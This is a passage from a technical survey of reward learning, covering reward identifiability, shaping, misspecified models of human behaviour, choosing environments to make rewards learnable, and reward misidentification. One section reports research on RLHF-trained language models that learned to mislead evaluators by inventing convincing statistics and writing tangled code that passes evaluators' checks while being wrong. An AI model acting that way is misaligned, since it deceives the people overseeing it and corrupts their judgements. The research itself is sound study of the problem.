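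The noise in the last two rows is useful if people make more mistakes on close calls, as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, because their error rate then shows how far apart two options are in value. If people never made mistakes, their choices would reveal only the order. Suppose they rank the dishwasher above the counter and the counter above the cupboard, where the dishwasher is worth 1, the cupboard is worth 0 and the counter's value is unknown. If the dishwasher jams half the time and a jam sends the mug to the cupboard, trying the dishwasher is worth 0.5 on average. The robot should try it rather than use the counter if the counter is worth 0.1, but not if the counter is worth 0.9, and the ranking is consistent with both values.

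### What an expert's lesser choices reveal

In the three-place example, an expert who always acts optimally goes to A, the dishwasher, every time. This shows that A is at least as good as B and C, but not which of B and C is better. The true column, the wrong learned column and a reward of 1 everywhere all fit these demonstrations, and more demonstrations from the same expert would not distinguish between them.

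An *entropy-regularised* expert maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. In a one-step choice, it picks each option with probability proportional to exp(r/α), where r is the option's reward and α is the weight on the bonus. If α = 0.5 and options A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the expert chooses A 66.5% of the time, B 24.5% and C 9.0%. An observer who knows α can recover the reward differences from these percentages. The difference between A and B is 0.5 × ln(66.5/24.5) ≈ 0.5, and the same calculation for B and C also gives 0.5. An observer who wrongly assumes α = 1 gets differences of 1 and 1, twice the true values.

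For tasks with many steps, Shehab and colleagues give a formula for every reward that fits such an expert. For a reward that stays the same over time, and with α = 1, it reads

r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + ν(s) − γ · (average of ν over the next state),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s and ν is any function at all of the state. The free part is a shaping term with Φ = −ν, averaged over the next state.

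These results assume unlimited data, so they overstate how much we can learn from a very skilled expert. With α = 0.05, the expert in the kitchen goes to the counter about once in 22,000 trips and to the cupboard about once in 485 million. We could not distinguish this expert from one who always acts optimally using any real dataset.

The ranking of feedback types can reverse when there is little data. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared four types on a small problem. With five pieces of feedback each, demonstrations ruled out the most rewards, because one demonstration counts against every alternative action at every state it visits, while a comparison adds only one constraint. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out the most, followed by corrections to the robot's path, demonstrations, and emergency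 stops.

### Which differences matter when conditions change

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use the result that two rewards rank all policies in the same order in a given environment if and only if they differ only by shaping, positive scaling and redistribution. A designer who will use the reward only in that environment, with the same discount factor, can ignore these differences.

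Shaping and scaling are the only ambiguities that stay harmless if the dynamics change. After a change, an agent may get into the cellar, where the learned reward is arbitrary. If somebody locks the dishwasher, what the agent does depends on the order of B and C, which made no difference while the dishwasher was open.

Redistribution can fail more severely. Skalse and Abate describe a grid with a slippery floor, where a step to the right lands the agent to the right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. As an illustration, suppose one reward gives 1 for each of these results, and another gives −1 for landing straight to the right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 on the slippery floor, so they make going right equally good there, and suitable values for the other directions make their averages match everywhere. On a dry floor, a step to the right always lands straight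 to the right, so the first reward gives 1 and the second gives −1.

Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new dynamics differ from the old ones, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can have any average value in the new environment. Their proof needs rewards that depend on the next state. Letting the reward depend only on the current state and action rules out redistribution, but it leaves another problem, because the shaping term becomes a fixed number attached to the action, computed under the old dynamics. In the kitchen example, the robot gets a bonus of 9 for the action "go to the kitchen" and loses 9 when it leaves. If somebody locks the kitchen door, the robot can keep pushing at it and collect 9 each time without ever losing any.

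Feedback from several environments can remove some of this ambiguity, as the next section describes. Often a designer has only one.

### Choosing among the rewards that fit

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most existing methods return an arbitrary reward that fits the feedback and then treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the answer with the smallest worst-case loss over all the rewards that fit.

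In their worked example, a simulated person called Alice values passing a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The learner has to estimate how much better she would do by always steering right than by always steering left, and the correct answer is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the rewards that still fit give answers from −0.62 to 1.02, so the learner can't be sure which policy is better. The robust answer is the midpoint, 0.2, which is wrong by at most 0.82, whereas the answer from an arbitrary fitting reward could be wrong by 1.64. The algorithm can only compare two given policies, but it also gives the designer a bound on the error, and a large bound is a reason to collect more feedback before using the answer.

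The same principle applies to the robot whose expert always used the dishwasher. If the dishwasher is locked and rewards lie between 0 and 1, always choosing the counter or always choosing the cupboard risks a regret of 1. Choosing between them by coin toss limits the expected regret to 0.5, which is the best guarantee available but still a poor one.

Preparing for the worst case can be too cautious. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) instead averages over a bounded set of the rewards that fit. A simple uniform average favours some expert policies over others, and the set is chosen to avoid this. For an optimal expert, in the states the expert visited, the average reward is 1 for the action the expert took and 0 for every other action. For an entropy-regularised expert, it is the logarithm of the action's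 probability.

In the kitchen, the average reward from the optimal expert is zero for both B and C, so it doesn't help the agent choose between them when the dishwasher is locked. The average rewards from the entropy-regularised expert are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, and the agent correctly goes to the counter. In longer tasks, the average reward mostly leads an agent to repeat what the expert did. When Lazzati and Metelli reversed the controls in a ten-by-ten grid, their agents behaved much like agents that simply matched the expert's states and actions as closely as they could.

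Shehab and colleagues prefer the simplest reward that fits the demonstrations. They allow the reward to change over time, and one of their algorithms finds a fitting reward with as few changes as possible. This is sensible if the true reward is simple, but the demonstrations can't confirm that it is.

### Wrong assumptions about the person

All these methods assume that the true reward is among those that fit the feedback. It may be excluded, because deciding which rewards fit requires a model of how people turn what they want into behaviour, and that model may be wrong. Skalse and Abate asked how wrong it can be before the inferred reward becomes useless. They measured the error in the inferred reward using a distance, described in a later section, that ignores shaping, scaling and redistribution. The distance is 0 for rewards that put all policies in the same order, 1 for rewards that put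 them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 for unrelated rewards.

Their result for the discount factor is the most surprising. Suppose a person discounts by 0.9 per step and the learner assumes 0.89. A potential of 100 on the kitchen adds 90 to the reward for entering and subtracts 100 for leaving. At 0.9, the penalty for leaving one step later is discounted to 90, so the two cancel and the person's behaviour doesn't change. At 0.89, the penalty is discounted to 89, so passing through the kitchen gains 1, as much as putting the mug in the dishwasher. A potential of 1,000 would make the gain 10. The person's behaviour is the same in every case, so the learner can't tell which reward produced it.

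The three standard models of behaviour are the optimal expert, the entropy-regularised expert and a similar noisy expert. Skalse and Abate prove that no method that relies on any of these models can guarantee a distance below 0.5, however close the two discount factors are. Published estimates of how steeply people discount the future differ by far more than 0.89 and 0.9 do.

The same limit applies if the learner is wrong about the dynamics, even for one action in one state. A person who walks right on the slippery floor could have either of the two reward functions in that example. A learner that models the floor as dry will infer that the person likes moving right on a dry floor, which is the opposite of the truth if the person has the second reward function.

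Small errors in the observed behaviour can also reverse the inferred order. With α = 0.5 and only two options, a person who values the dishwasher 0.001 more than the counter picks it 50.05% of the time, and a person with the opposite preference picks it 49.95% of the time. Assuming that every reward has the same overall size doesn't help, because most of that size can come from shaping terms that have no effect on behaviour. A person so close to indifferent would hardly mind the mistake, though. The distance is large because it compares only the order of policies, regardless of how much is at stake.

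Errors in α do no harm at all, since they only rescale the reward.

These theorems concern the worst case, so a single bad pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee. It would be strange to want a reward that adds 90 at one door and takes away 100 at the next. Skalse and Abate accept that excluding such rewards in advance might avoid some of the results, provided the true reward isn't excluded too.

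The experimental evidence is milder. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced those errors. Most methods could use much better models. They assume constant discounting and indifference to risk, but people often avoid risk and seem to discount hyperbolically, which means that their impatience is greatest over short delays.

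Learning the model of behaviour from the same data as the reward doesn't solve the problem. A person who perfectly maximises a reward behaves exactly like one who perfectly minimises its negative, so we can't tell from behaviour alone which description is right. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out such degenerate answers.

### When raters are fooled

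The formulas used to fit comparisons and success labels treat human mistakes as random errors, which average out with enough data. But the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object misled everyone watching from that angle in the same way, so their mistakes would not average out.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training produces this effect in language models without anyone instructing them to mislead. One model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and another wrote programs. Both tasks have known correct answers, so the researchers could check the human evaluators' judgments.

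They trained one version of the question-answering model with a reward network that had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and another with a network that had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. They had too little human data to train a reward network for programming. A pilot study showed that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests, so they set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise.

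The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs, allowing three minutes per answer and ten per program. The evaluators didn't know which version of the model they were judging, and they earned more when they were right. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that they accepted as correct, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

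| Task and training reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points respectively, but the models' accuracy barely improved. In the first case, evaluators ended up misjudging 58.5% of all answers, right and wrong, which is worse than chance.

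The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued consistently for one answer, whereas the earlier version had sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3%, but only the earlier model's program failed the evaluator's first test.

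Laziness doesn't explain the results, because evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds against 540), and most evaluators got worse at judging answers, from 71% in one setting to 90% in another. When Wen and colleagues trained models directly on whether the answer was correct, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which points to the faulty reward as the cause.

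Evaluators had only three minutes for a 5,000-token passage and would surely have caught more in an hour. But the people whose judgements were used to train the first reward network had no time limit, and training on that network still had this effect. The programming result is weaker evidence about human feedback, because training used a rule in place of people. The rule's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, though, almost as high as the 0.63 between evaluators. The models were also small, at about seven billion parameters, and the experiment can't show whether a stronger model would mislead people more or be right more often.

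A success classifier fitted to the evaluators' verdicts on the wrong answers in the first row would give such answers about a 65% probability of being correct. More verdicts from the same evaluators would make that figure more precise but would not correct the error.

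## Changing the environment so that the reward is easier to learn

In the original kitchen, an optimal expert's trips to the dishwasher don't show whether the counter or the cupboard is the better second choice. If somebody locks the dishwasher, the expert must choose between the two. If it goes to the counter even once, the counter must be worth at least as much as the cupboard, which rules out the learned column that gave the cupboard 0.5 and the counter nothing.

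An *environmental perturbation* is a change to an environment's dynamics, layout or starting states. Locking the dishwasher after training revealed an error in the learned reward, and the agent incurred a regret of 0.5. If the designer instead locks it while collecting demonstrations, the expert's choice corrects the error before any agent acts on the reward.

The designer learns nothing new from some changes. If only the counter is blocked, the expert still goes to the dishwasher. If both are blocked, the expert has to use the cupboard, which doesn't reveal a preference because there is no other option. The designer needs changes that make the expert choose between options when it is still unknown which the expert prefers.

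### How many changes it takes

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how many environments a learner needs if it can set the dynamics however it likes. In their model, each state has a fixed reward that the expert collects on arrival. The expert acts optimally, and the learner sees what the expert would do in every state. The procedure has three steps:

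1. Pair up the states. In each pair, let the expert either stay put or move to the other state for good. One environment can hold all the pairs at once, so each environment halves the number of candidates for the best state. Repeat until one is left, then find the worst state the same way.
2. Make the best and worst states impossible to leave. In every other state, let the expert either stay for good or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst state otherwise.
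3. Adjust p separately for each state, halving the range of possible values each time.

In the kitchen, the gamble is a dishwasher that sometimes jams and sends the mug to the cupboard. We can set the dishwasher's value to 1 and the cupboard's to 0. If the expert prefers a 60% chance of the dishwasher to the counter, but prefers the counter to a 40% chance of the dishwasher, then the counter is worth between 0.4 and 0.6.

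The number of environments needed grows with the logarithm of the number of states. With 1,000 states, finding the best state takes about 10 environments, finding the worst takes another 10, and determining every other reward value to within 0.01 takes about 7 more. A million states would need about 47 environments instead of 27.

The scale of the reward and a constant added to every state's reward remain unknown. Neither affects the best policy in any environment, so Amin and Singh compare them to a choice of units. Their guarantee also excludes an expert who is indifferent between all states, because such an expert may behave in any way.

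Few designers can change the environment so freely, but adding walls is more realistic. Amin and Singh give an example on a grid, where an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x and passes through another square, y, on the way. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps y is too, but less so. A designer can find out which by adding walls that separate the routes to x and y. In one layout, the agent goes to y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11. With a discount factor of 0.8, this would mean that y is worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of what x is worth.

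When the learner can only choose from a fixed set of environments, Amin and Singh use a greedy rule that picks the environment sure to eliminate the largest volume of the rewards that still fit, whatever the expert does there. They prove that if the best possible strategy can eliminate a certain volume with n environments, the greedy rule comes within 1% of the total volume with at most 4.6n.

They tested an approximate version in ten-by-ten mazes where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. They measured error as the largest mistake in the estimated reward of any square. Learning from a single maze gave an error above 5 even in the best of 100 mazes with the method's settings tuned, so the learner couldn't reliably tell what the main goal was worth. After 25 mazes, the greedy rule had an error of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two ways of drawing mazes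 at random. The greedy rule reached 0.97 after 16 mazes, and the random methods seemed to have stopped improving.

### When two environments are enough

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that observing an entropy-regularised expert in two environments can determine the reward up to a constant.

They start by counting what one environment leaves open. With n states and k actions, the reward has n × k values. In each state the expert's choice probabilities add up to 1, so they supply only k − 1 independent facts, and n values remain free. These are the arbitrary numbers ν(s) in the formula from the last section, one per state. A second environment gives another formula for the same reward, so the two must agree for every state and action:

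α · ln π₁(a | s) + ν₁(s) − γ₁ · (average of ν₁ over the next state in environment 1)
= α · ln π₂(a | s) + ν₂(s) − γ₂ · (average of ν₂ over the next state in environment 2).

The learner knows the dynamics, the discount factors and both policies, so only ν₁ and ν₂ are unknown. The two environments are sufficiently different if these equations determine ν₁ and ν₂ up to a constant.

For example, a robot in a two-room house can stay in the hall or go to the kitchen, and in the kitchen it can stay or leave. Suppose the learned reward includes the earlier potential of 10 on the kitchen, which adds 9 to the reward for going there. While the door is open, changes to later rewards cancel this bonus. In the second environment the door is locked, so both actions in the hall leave the robot where it is, and the expert can prefer one only because of its immediate reward. If the bonus were part of the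 true reward, the expert would push at the locked door more often than it stood still. If it does both equally often, the two actions have the same reward. The same comparison works in the kitchen, and together with the open-door behaviour it determines the whole reward up to a constant.

Suppose the house also has an attic, and the designer locks the attic door instead. The kitchen door works as before, so the bonus still cancels and both experts' behaviour still fits a reward that includes it. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the general case. The reward stays ambiguous if a potential in one environment would change the reward in exactly the same way as a potential in the other, even if the two potentials differ.

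*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) puts the condition in a form that a computer can check. In an environment with n states, the equations have 2n unknowns, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the system's rank, meaning its number of independent equations, is 2n − 1. The house with two rooms has four unknowns and needs a rank of three, which locking the kitchen door provides.

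Two experts in the same environment can also be enough if they discount the future differently and the learner knows both discount factors. A potential that cancels under one discount factor doesn't cancel under the other. The same effect misled the learner in Skalse and Abate's theorems.

Rolland and colleagues also prove that some rewards can't be learned from any number of experts. If each day's weather depends only on the previous day's, a bonus for rainy days never affects what an expert does. An agent trained on the wrong bonus would still behave correctly, as long as it can't influence the weather either.

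In practice, the learner has to estimate the dynamics, and the rank is very sensitive to small errors in that estimate. These errors can make dependent equations look independent, so two environments that differ in no useful way can appear to pass the test. The rank also doesn't show how many demonstrations the learner needs. A second environment might determine the reward in principle but provide so little information about one part of it that no realistic dataset would be large enough.

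### Looking for the environment where the current reward would fail

The learner can also choose each environment in the light of what the expert has done so far. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, have the learner keep a probability for each candidate reward. It looks for the environment in which even the best plan it can make with its current knowledge has a high expected regret:

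next environment = the T that maximises (the minimum over policies π of the average regret of π in T),

where the average is over the candidate rewards, weighted by their probabilities.

For example, suppose the learner gives equal probability to the true column and the wrong learned column. With the dishwasher open, going there is the best choice under both, so the expected regret is zero. With the dishwasher locked, either remaining choice has a regret of 0.5 with probability one half, so the expected regret is 0.25. If only the cupboard is available, the regret is zero because no plan could do better. The rule therefore selects the environment where only the dishwasher is locked. It also gives no weight to uncertainty that doesn't affect behaviour in any available environment, so fewer demonstrations are needed.

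In the first test, a simulated expert walked to the nearest of three goals while avoiding lava, and the learner could place obstacles. After three mazes with two demonstrations each, the learner had found all three goals and most of the lava. In a single fixed maze, the expert visited only the nearest goal, so the learner could not have found the other two. Three mazes with randomly placed obstacles weren't enough to find all the goals either.

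They then used neural reward networks, trained with an adversarial method described later, on a maze with continuous movement and three simulated robots. The learner chose among 20 variants of each task and received 50 demonstrations in total. The researchers trained new agents on the finished reward in 10 further variants. In the table, 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the expert's performance.

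| Training | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward, chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Learned reward, random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| Learned reward, one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Copying the expert's actions, one environment | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Using several environments helped on all three robots, but choosing the environments carefully did not clearly help on Hopper or HalfCheetah, where the differences are well within the margin of error. On Swimmer, an agent that copied the expert's actions did far better than agents trained on any of the learned rewards, apparently because the same movements work whatever the gravity or body shape. Learning a reward is only worthwhile if the right behaviour changes with the environment.

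In the continuous maze, extra demonstrations in the original layout did not significantly improve performance. With demonstrations in chosen layouts, performance in the 20 training variants rose and levelled off at about 65% of the expert's after 25 demonstrations.

### Information as curvature

Kleine Buening and colleagues gave no guarantee of how many demonstrations their method needs. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proves such a guarantee for a different method. This method estimates how much a demonstration in each environment would reveal about the reward, and which part of the reward it would reveal.

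Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is entropy-regularised with a known α. The learner finds the weights by minimising a loss. If the loss rises steeply when the weights change in some direction, the data determine that combination of weights well, whereas many values fit equally well if the loss stays flat. Villin and colleagues define information as the *curvature* of the loss, which measures how sharply it rises.

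For a single choice, the curvature is easy to calculate. Let v list the change in each option's reward. Then

curvature along v = (1/α) × (variance of v over the expert's choices).

Suppose α is 0.5 and the reward changes by +1 for the counter and −1 for the cupboard. With the dishwasher open, the expert chooses the dishwasher 66.5% of the time, the counter 24.5% and the cupboard 9.0%, which gives a variance of 0.31 and a curvature of 0.62. With the dishwasher locked, the expert chooses the counter 73% of the time and the cupboard 27%, and the curvature is 1.57. The locked kitchen is more informative because two thirds of the trips in the open kitchen end at the dishwasher, and those trips provide no information about how the counter compares with the cupboard.

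Some changes to the reward have zero curvature. Adding 1 to every option's reward has zero variance, so a constant can't be learned in any kitchen. Changing the dishwasher's reward also has zero curvature when the dishwasher is locked. Over a longer run, potential shaping has zero curvature too. The calculation for longer runs counts only variation from the expert's choices, not from luck, such as whether the dishwasher jammed.

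Curvature adds up over demonstrations. To choose the next environment, the learner divides the curvature that a demonstration in each one would add by the curvature it already has, and finds the direction in which this ratio is largest. Villin and colleagues call this largest ratio the *information gain*. After ten demonstrations with the dishwasher open, an eleventh has a ratio of 0.1 in every direction that the kitchen can reveal. A demonstration with the dishwasher locked has a ratio of up to 0.3.

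An agent's loss in an environment is provably at most the information gain there multiplied by a measure of the remaining uncertainty. So the environment where there is the most information to gain is also the one where the current reward could fail worst, and a demonstration there reduces both the uncertainty and the risk of failure.

There is one difficulty. The curvature depends on how often the expert would choose each option, which depends on the unknown reward. The method therefore has two phases:

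1. In the warm-up, cycle through all the available environments in turn (a *round-robin*), collecting the same number of demonstrations in each.
2. Estimate the reward from all the demonstrations so far.
3. Use this estimate to calculate the information gain of every available environment.
4. Ask the expert for a demonstration in the one with the largest gain, then return to step 2.

In their experiments, Villin and colleagues replaced the largest ratio in step 3 with the log-determinant, a score that takes every direction into account. The theorem covers both versions, but the log-determinant worked better on unseen environments.

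### What the error bound guarantees

Suppose the learner asks for m demonstrations in each of n rounds, and the warm-up takes no more than half of the rounds. If m is not too large, then with high probability the true return that an agent loses in any environment P, including one the learner never saw, is at most of the order

d⋆ · d / (n · m) + g(P) · B²,

ignoring logarithmic factors. The number d counts the independent directions of the reward that the available environments can reveal between them. The related number d⋆ is larger when random events make the demonstrations noisier. B is a limit on the size of the weights, and g(P) is the largest curvature that P has in directions that none of the available environments reveals.

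Doubling the number of demonstrations halves the first term. The number of available environments doesn't affect that term, only the length of the warm-up. A round-robin learner, which keeps cycling through every environment, gets a weaker guarantee when there are many. If only one of 100 environments is informative, it uses 99% of its demonstrations on the others.

The second term is a bias that more demonstrations can't reduce. If the cellar is locked in every available version of the house, the expert never shows what the cellar is worth, and an agent in a house with an open cellar may lose return as a result. The bias disappears if the available environments reveal everything that matters in P. The designer can only reduce it by adding an environment where the cellar is open.

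The bound favours active choice over round-robin only when there are more environments than directions to learn. The main experiments had 10 environments and up to 99 directions, so the bound doesn't predict the advantage measured there.

### Ten environments and a hundred mazes

Each of these experiments used 10 randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. A simulated expert gave 100 demonstrations, one per round. Villin and colleagues then trained an agent on the learned reward in each of 1,000 unseen environments and recorded the largest loss of true return in any of them.

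The experiments used sets of environments with different amounts of diversity, measured by comparing what each environment leaves undetermined about the reward. If two environments leave the same directions undetermined, the angle between those directions is zero and the second environment adds nothing new. In the "uniformly diverse" sets, the environments all differed from one another by similar amounts. In the "arbitrarily diverse" sets, some were close to many others and some were isolated. The table gives the worst-case loss multiplied by 100, averaged over 20 runs.

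| How the learner chose environments | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|
| By information gain from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Round-robin warm-up, then information gain | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' method | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Round-robin throughout | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| One fixed environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| One fixed environment, copying the expert | 15.1 | 20.0 |

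In the uniformly diverse sets, almost all of the benefit came from having more than one environment, and every method of choosing them cut the loss from about 18 to about 3. The choice mattered much more in the arbitrarily diverse sets. Cycling through all ten environments reduced the loss from 24.4 to 19.6, which was hardly better than copying the expert's actions. Choosing by information gain reduced it to 12.6. In these sets the learner mostly chose environments that had much in common with many others, along with the most isolated one, which provided information the others couldn't.

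The warm-up that the proof requires made the results slightly worse. Villin and colleagues used a third of the demonstrations for it, which raised the loss on the training environments in the arbitrarily diverse sets by about 15% compared with no warm-up. They suggest that the active rule may serve the same purpose without a warm-up, since it tends to start with environments that reveal something new.

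The second experiment used sets of 100 mazes on a seven-by-seven grid. The expert always started in the same corner and earned a reward for waiting at any of three goals, each with a different value. The learner needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case loss that round-robin reached with 100 when it chose mazes by information gain from the start, and about 60 when it used the warm-up.

The expert's earlier answers help in choosing the next maze. Villin and colleagues also tried choosing the whole sequence of environments in advance, as a laboratory might if the expert were available for only one session. This worked well in the small random environments, where the best version had a worst-case loss of 12.6 on unseen environments, but it did worse than round-robin in the mazes.

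### Why an unsolvable maze can help

In about a third of the mazes, walls cut the expert off from every goal, and the learner often chose these mazes. An entropy-regularised expert that can't reach a goal moves at random, which shows that none of the squares it can reach is worth more than the others.

In a solvable maze, it is hard to learn whether squares other than the goal carry small rewards, because the expert crosses some of them on its way to the goal. In Amin and Singh's grid, for example, an expert heading for x passes through y, and the learner can't tell whether y is also rewarded. Once the goal is removed, only such small rewards could influence the expert. If the expert then shows no preference, the learner can rule them out.

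Kleine Buening and colleagues, by contrast, considered unsolvable mazes a waste of the expert's time. Their rule would not select such a maze if the learner already thought all the reachable squares were worth about the same, because no plan would then have much regret. A rule based on information can still select it because it could help confirm that belief, and the belief may matter in another maze.

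The benefit also depends on people moving randomly when they are indifferent. Someone in a maze with no way to reach the goal might just stand still. A learner that models indifference as random movement would then infer that the person likes the square they are standing on.

### Why near-identical changes bring no benefit

Villin and colleagues also built sets of *equivalent* environments, which all leave the same directions undetermined. All the methods performed about equally well on these sets, and learning from one environment was as good as learning from ten. Demonstrations in the additional environments can reduce random error, but they can't reveal anything that more demonstrations in the first environment wouldn't.

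Visual similarity is a poor guide to whether two environments are equivalent for learning the reward. Repainting the kitchen or moving the mug half a metre changes every camera image, but the expert still takes the mug to the dishwasher, so the demonstrations don't show whether the expert prefers the counter or the cupboard. Locking the dishwasher barely changes the images, but it makes the expert choose between the two. A designer who varies lighting, textures and positions at random may therefore collect demonstrations in a thousand kitchens and still not know what the robot should do when the dishwasher is locked.

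Equivalence matters less if the agent will only work in equivalent environments. A reward learned in one of them transfers perfectly to the others, and any part of the reward left undetermined doesn't affect the agent's behaviour there.

### What the expert has to get right

All these methods rely on an expert who adapts correctly to every change. In Villin and colleagues' experiments, the expert was a program that calculated the right policy for each environment. A person in a rearranged kitchen may pull at the locked dishwasher out of habit, and a learner that assumes the person knows about the lock will infer that pulling the handle is rewarding. Practice before the demonstrations would reduce this problem but make each demonstration more expensive.

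Villin and colleagues extend their bound to some mistaken experts. If a slightly wrong reward would explain the expert's behaviour in every environment, the learned reward transfers about as well as the expert's own behaviour, and more demonstrations can't remove the remaining error. The extension covers a person who is slightly confused about the goal, but not the person at the locked dishwasher, whose mistake occurs only in the changed kitchen.

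It also covers a wrong value of α. This error only rescales the inferred reward, which was harmless in the last section because only the order of policies mattered there. In this method, the new agent also gets a bonus for random behaviour, so a reward on the wrong scale makes it too random or not random enough. The bound on the extra loss grows with the square of the relative error, so it is four times as large for a 20% error as for a 10% error.

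The environments in these experiments were also tiny. The largest had 49 squares and five actions, so the learner could store a separate weight for each of the 245 combinations and calculate the best policy exactly. A camera image has far too many possible values for that. Villin and colleagues propose treating the last layer of a reward network as the weighted sum and measuring curvature only there, but they haven't tested it. The learner also has to find a good policy for each environment every time it updates the reward, which is slow with many environments. The closest test with neural networks is Kleine Buening and colleagues' robot experiments, where choosing environments was not consistently better than varying them at random.

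The approach makes most sense when changing the environment takes much less effort than collecting a demonstration. In a driving simulator, for example, a program can alter the road conditions instantly, but every demonstration takes a skilled driver's time.

### Rewards that evolve under different conditions

The environment also shapes rewards that nobody demonstrates. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, let a population of around 130 to 150 agents evolve its own rewards. An agent's energy rises when it eats and falls as it moves or simply stays alive. Agents with more energy are more likely to have offspring and less likely to die. Each agent learns its behaviour from scratch by reinforcement learning, using the reward

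r = w₁ × (food eaten) + 0.01 × w₂ × (strength of movement).

Each new agent inherits the weights w₁ and w₂ from its parent, with small random changes. Survival and reproduction replace the true return used in Singh and colleagues' optimal reward problem, and no outside program scores the agents.

The weights started near zero. After about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, the weight on food was almost always positive in all five runs. The weight on movement was slightly negative in three runs, which saves energy by discouraging movement, and strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a reward for movement helps newborn agents explore before they have found any food, although it wastes energy later.

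They then varied the conditions:

| Condition | Weight on food | Weight on movement |
|---|---|---|
| Food spread evenly | Clearly positive | Slightly negative or strongly positive |
| Same food supply in a smaller area | Slightly positive | No clear trend |
| Food gathered in the centre | Hardly changed | Hardly changed |
| Food moving from corner to corner | Clearly positive | Mostly negative in all five runs |

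In the smaller area, agents ate about 4.5 times as much per step. Food was so easy to find that agents with poor rewards survived too, and selection had little effect. When food moved between corners, agents ate about as much as in the original setting, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why the weight on movement became mostly negative. Kanagawa and Doya argue that learning mattered more to survival when food moved, and that this favoured rewards that save energy.

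A part of the reward that makes little difference to survival can drift, much as a learner can't determine a reward that makes no difference to an expert's choices. When the experimenters added poor food, which gave a fifth of the normal energy, its reward weight was negative in some runs and positive in others. When they tried poisonous food, which costs energy, its weight was positive in most runs, so the agents' own reward encouraged them to eat poison. The populations still survived because the weight on normal food was larger.

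## Choosing the training behaviour and the network's inputs

Even in a fixed environment, the designer chooses which runs people compare and which measurements of each run the network receives. Designers usually check these choices by test accuracy, the share of new comparisons that the network predicts correctly. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) showed that a network can have a test accuracy above 90% even when an agent trained with it almost always fails.

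### Accurate networks, failing agents

The researchers used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot has to bring a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it has to scratch a spot on a person's arm. For each task, they trained an expert on the true reward and recorded 324 runs, replacing anywhere from none to all of the expert's actions with random ones. A program then used the true reward to label every possible pair of runs, which gives 324 × 323 / 2 = 52,326 comparisons. The labels contained no mistakes, and the network received all the information it needed to work out the true reward.

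| Task | Test accuracy | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The test pairs came from separate runs, so the network hadn't just memorised its training data. The agents did learn. When Tien and colleagues scored both Reacher agents with the learned reward, the failing one earned 45.0 and the successful one 3.4. The failing agents also scored higher than the successful ones in the other two tasks.

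The failing Reacher agent folded its arm and spun very fast. The network correctly scored runs with a folded arm below runs that reached the target, but it gave a high score to fast spinning, which the training runs didn't include.

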